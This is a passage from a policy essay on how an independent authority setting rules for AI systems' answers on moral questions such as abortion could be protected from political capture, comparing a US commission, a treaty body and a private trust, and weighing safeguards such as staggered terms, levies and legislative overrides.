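The commission's defenders might ask for an exception like the Fed's. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court said that the tradition of independent central banking did not have to stay as it was in 1791, as long as the modern bank remained consistent with the principles behind the early banks. Defenders could propose a principle broad enough to cover AI answers as well as money, for example that politicians should not control something everybody relies on if they could manipulate it for short-term advantage.

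However, the Court stated the principle more narrowly, as keeping monetary policy free from political interference. *SCOTUS*, by the law firm Jones Day, describes the Court's footnote on new powers for the Fed as barring any powers that have little connection to monetary policy. The footnote is worded more cautiously than that, but it gives an AI regulator no reason for optimism.

The rest of the early record doesn't help the case for an independent AI authority either. In *Slaughter*, the dissenters pointed to three boards from the country's first years, which dealt with war debts, coinage and government borrowing. The majority replied that the president could remove the boards' members at will. The early federal body that handled information was the post office, and in *Myers* the Court upheld the dismissal of a postmaster. In 1791, the year Congress chartered the First Bank, the states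 ratified the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. This history is a better argument for keeping the federal government out of AI answers than for creating an independent federal body to control them.

A court might be easier to protect than a commission. A body like Abiri's AI Court, which decides complaints from users, might count as one of the specialised courts whose status *Slaughter* left undecided. Ordinary federal judges are safer still, because the Constitution lets them serve for life. But judges need a law to apply, so Congress would have to write the abortion rule rather than delegate it.

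### A body created by treaty

Suppose instead that twenty countries create the authority by treaty and appoint its members together. Each country promises to make developers in its territory follow the rules. A new government in one country cannot dismiss the members, but it can tell its own regulator to stop applying the abortion rule. If appointments require consensus, it can also block them until the authority lacks a quorum, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body. It may also be able to withdraw from the treaty after giving notice.

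The best defence would be a treaty court that can cancel a national decision, as the EU's Court of Justice cancelled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor. Few treaties outside the EU give a court that power. Governments would also have less reason to confront a neighbour over what AI tells its citizens about abortion than over a shared currency, especially if they wanted to ignore some of the authority's other rules themselves.

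The authority might never receive power over abortion. During negotiations over the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, Ireland obtained a protocol that protected its constitutional ban on abortion from EU law. Other countries would probably ask for similar exemptions from an AI treaty. Abiri doubts that people in different countries will accept a single global set of rules, so he suggests a shared set with local additions. Local additions would make the treaty easier to keep, but the new government could use one to write in its preferred answer about abortion.

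The treaty body would most likely fail at national enforcement. It could keep meeting and issuing rules for years while AI systems in one country did not follow its rule on abortion.

### A private trust

A private trust could write a standard for AI answers and license a quality mark to developers that follow it. Hospitals and schools might then buy only systems with the mark. If the trustees chose their own successors, the new government could not appoint or dismiss them.

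A government could still put pressure on the developers. The easiest way would be to stop buying systems that carry the authority's mark. A US president could also have the FTC investigate whether competing companies are breaking antitrust law by agreeing on common answers, since he can now dismiss commissioners who object.

The trust could defend itself with the First Amendment, because its standard is its own speech. Anthropic's victory in California would support this defence, but that ruling left the government free to choose its suppliers. Long licences with a penalty for leaving early would help a little, but some developers would refuse to sign them.

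The trust would fail if its largest licensee left. Suppose five developers pay fees in proportion to their number of users, and one has half the users. If that developer gives up the mark to win government contracts, the trust loses half its income. The other four still have to follow a rule that their biggest competitor no longer follows, and some of them will probably leave too.

A trust would also have trouble explaining who gave it the right to decide. Abiri argues that Meta's Oversight Board can make content moderation fairer without justifying why Meta or its board should have so much power over public speech. Trustees who decide what millions of people hear about abortion would face the same problem.

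The trust would probably outlive a federal commission, but its abortion rule might not survive. The trustees could keep their seats and endowment income even after every large developer had abandoned the rule, and the rule matters more than the trust to somebody asking an AI system about abortion.

### What the safeguards would cost

The authority would make fewer enemies with a narrow mandate. It could require AI systems to give accurate medical facts and to tell users when a government had demanded a change in their answers, but leave moral questions alone. Critics could check much of this work against evidence. The drawback is that companies and governments would still decide the moral questions, which are the reason people wanted an independent authority.

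Staggered terms slow capture. With nine members serving nine years each and one seat falling vacant every year, a government fills only four seats in a four-year term. It gains a majority in its fifth year if it is re-elected. Requiring two-thirds of parliament to approve each member also gives the opposition a say, unless one party holds two-thirds of parliament, as Fidesz did and Tisza now does. When no party does, either side can leave seats on the authority empty by rejecting every candidate. Senior judges could fill a seat after six months of deadlock, but this would give politicians another reason to capture the courts. None of these rules would help a US commission whose members the president can dismiss.

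Independent income protects an authority from budget cuts by a hostile government. A levy on developers would work best if the law set a minimum and made payment automatic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received money only when its director asked for it, so a director who opposed its work could cut off its funding by not asking. But a levy would give the authority a financial interest in the growth of the companies it regulated. The authority's spending would also face less scrutiny, as happened at Hungary's central bank when it moved profits into its foundations.

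The authority's work could be split between several bodies, with one writing the rules, another hearing complaints and a third testing the systems. This would make capture harder only if an attacker needed to control all of them. In Poland, control of the Constitutional Tribunal was enough to protect many of the government's other measures. Alternatively, competing authorities could each write a full set of rules and let developers choose between them, so that capturing one authority would not change every system's answers. But developers would then tend to choose the most lenient authority, and users might get contradictory answers without knowing why.

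Publishing the reasons for rules makes interference easier to notice. Abiri recommends rulebooks in plain language, a public record of every change, and advance notice of important ones. Anyone could then compare the reasons for a new rule on abortion with the reasons for the old one. But publication takes time and gives opponents more to quote out of context.

Proper procedure can also help an authority that does not deserve trust. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which Chinese respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a proper legal form, despite the absence of independent courts or guaranteed rights. Respectful treatment and a chance to be heard had a larger effect. A captured authority could offer all of these and still decide as the government wished. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which institutions adopt the forms of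 accountability without accepting any real constraint.

Public participation would give the authority some of the input legitimacy it otherwise lacks. A government would find it harder to blame a corrupt elite for an abortion rule that voters had approved in a referendum. Private drafting might produce a better text, but it would be an easy target for populists. However, a majority can vote for a rule that harms a minority, and a government elected four years after the referendum can claim a more recent mandate. Participation would probably help most if the authority had to answer the public's main proposals in writing and hold a new vote on the rule at fixed intervals.

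With a lawful override, a legislature could replace a single rule without touching the authority's members, money or powers. Canada's constitution similarly lets legislatures override certain rights for five years at a time. For an AI value authority, the law could require two public votes six months apart and make the replacement rule expire after the next election. A government angry about the authority's rule on abortion could then get that rule replaced, which would do less damage than capturing the authority.

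An override would leave the authority unable to protect a minority from a determined majority. Some governments would also use the override and still attack the authority. Hungary's governing party could overrule the Constitutional Court by amending the constitution, but it packed the court as well. An override would therefore protect the authority much better from a government that cares about one decision than from one that wants to control every decision. In the United States, the override would have to be an ordinary law, which a president could veto.

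### Whether the authority should survive

All these safeguards assume that the authority deserves protection. If its members are wrong or a party has captured it, the same rules would make it hard to correct, as happened with Hungary's Constitutional Court.

Experts can also agree on something that later generations reject. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. If AI systems had existed in 1960, an authority that followed medical opinion would probably have made them tell gay users they were ill. Strong legal protection would have helped the authority resist a government that wanted to suppress medical facts, but it would also have helped it resist gay people who demanded a change.

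A mistake of this kind could be especially hard to notice if most people used the systems that repeated it. An AI value authority would influence how people learn about moral questions, including whether the authority had decided well, whereas an unwise interest rate does not stop anybody from reading criticism of the central bank. That influence is a strong reason to keep questions about the authority and its critics out of its mandate.

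A government would also gain more from controlling the authority than from controlling most other regulators. Hungary's Media Council had to deal with broadcasters one at a time, and Klubrádió could move online after losing its frequency. A captured AI value authority could change the answers of every widely used system with one rule. The more developers it covered and the more strictly it enforced its decisions, the more a government would gain by capturing it. Strong protection against attack could increase that gain, because a party that captured the authority despite the protection would expect to keep control after losing an election.

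Without an authority, however, companies would still decide these questions, and governments would still pressure the companies in private. An authority that published its rules and reasons could be an improvement even if it did not last, because a government that wanted different answers about abortion would at least have to act in public.

The best compromise is probably to protect members from losing their jobs over an unpopular rule, while letting the legislature openly replace the rule. The law could also close the authority after a fixed period, such as twelve years, unless legislators renewed it. The danger is that an opponent would only have to block the renewal, as Andrew Jackson did when he vetoed the Second Bank's new charter. That risk is easier to accept for an AI value authority than for a central bank, because a country needs somebody to set interest rates to manage its currency,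 but it can let several AI systems give different answers about abortion.
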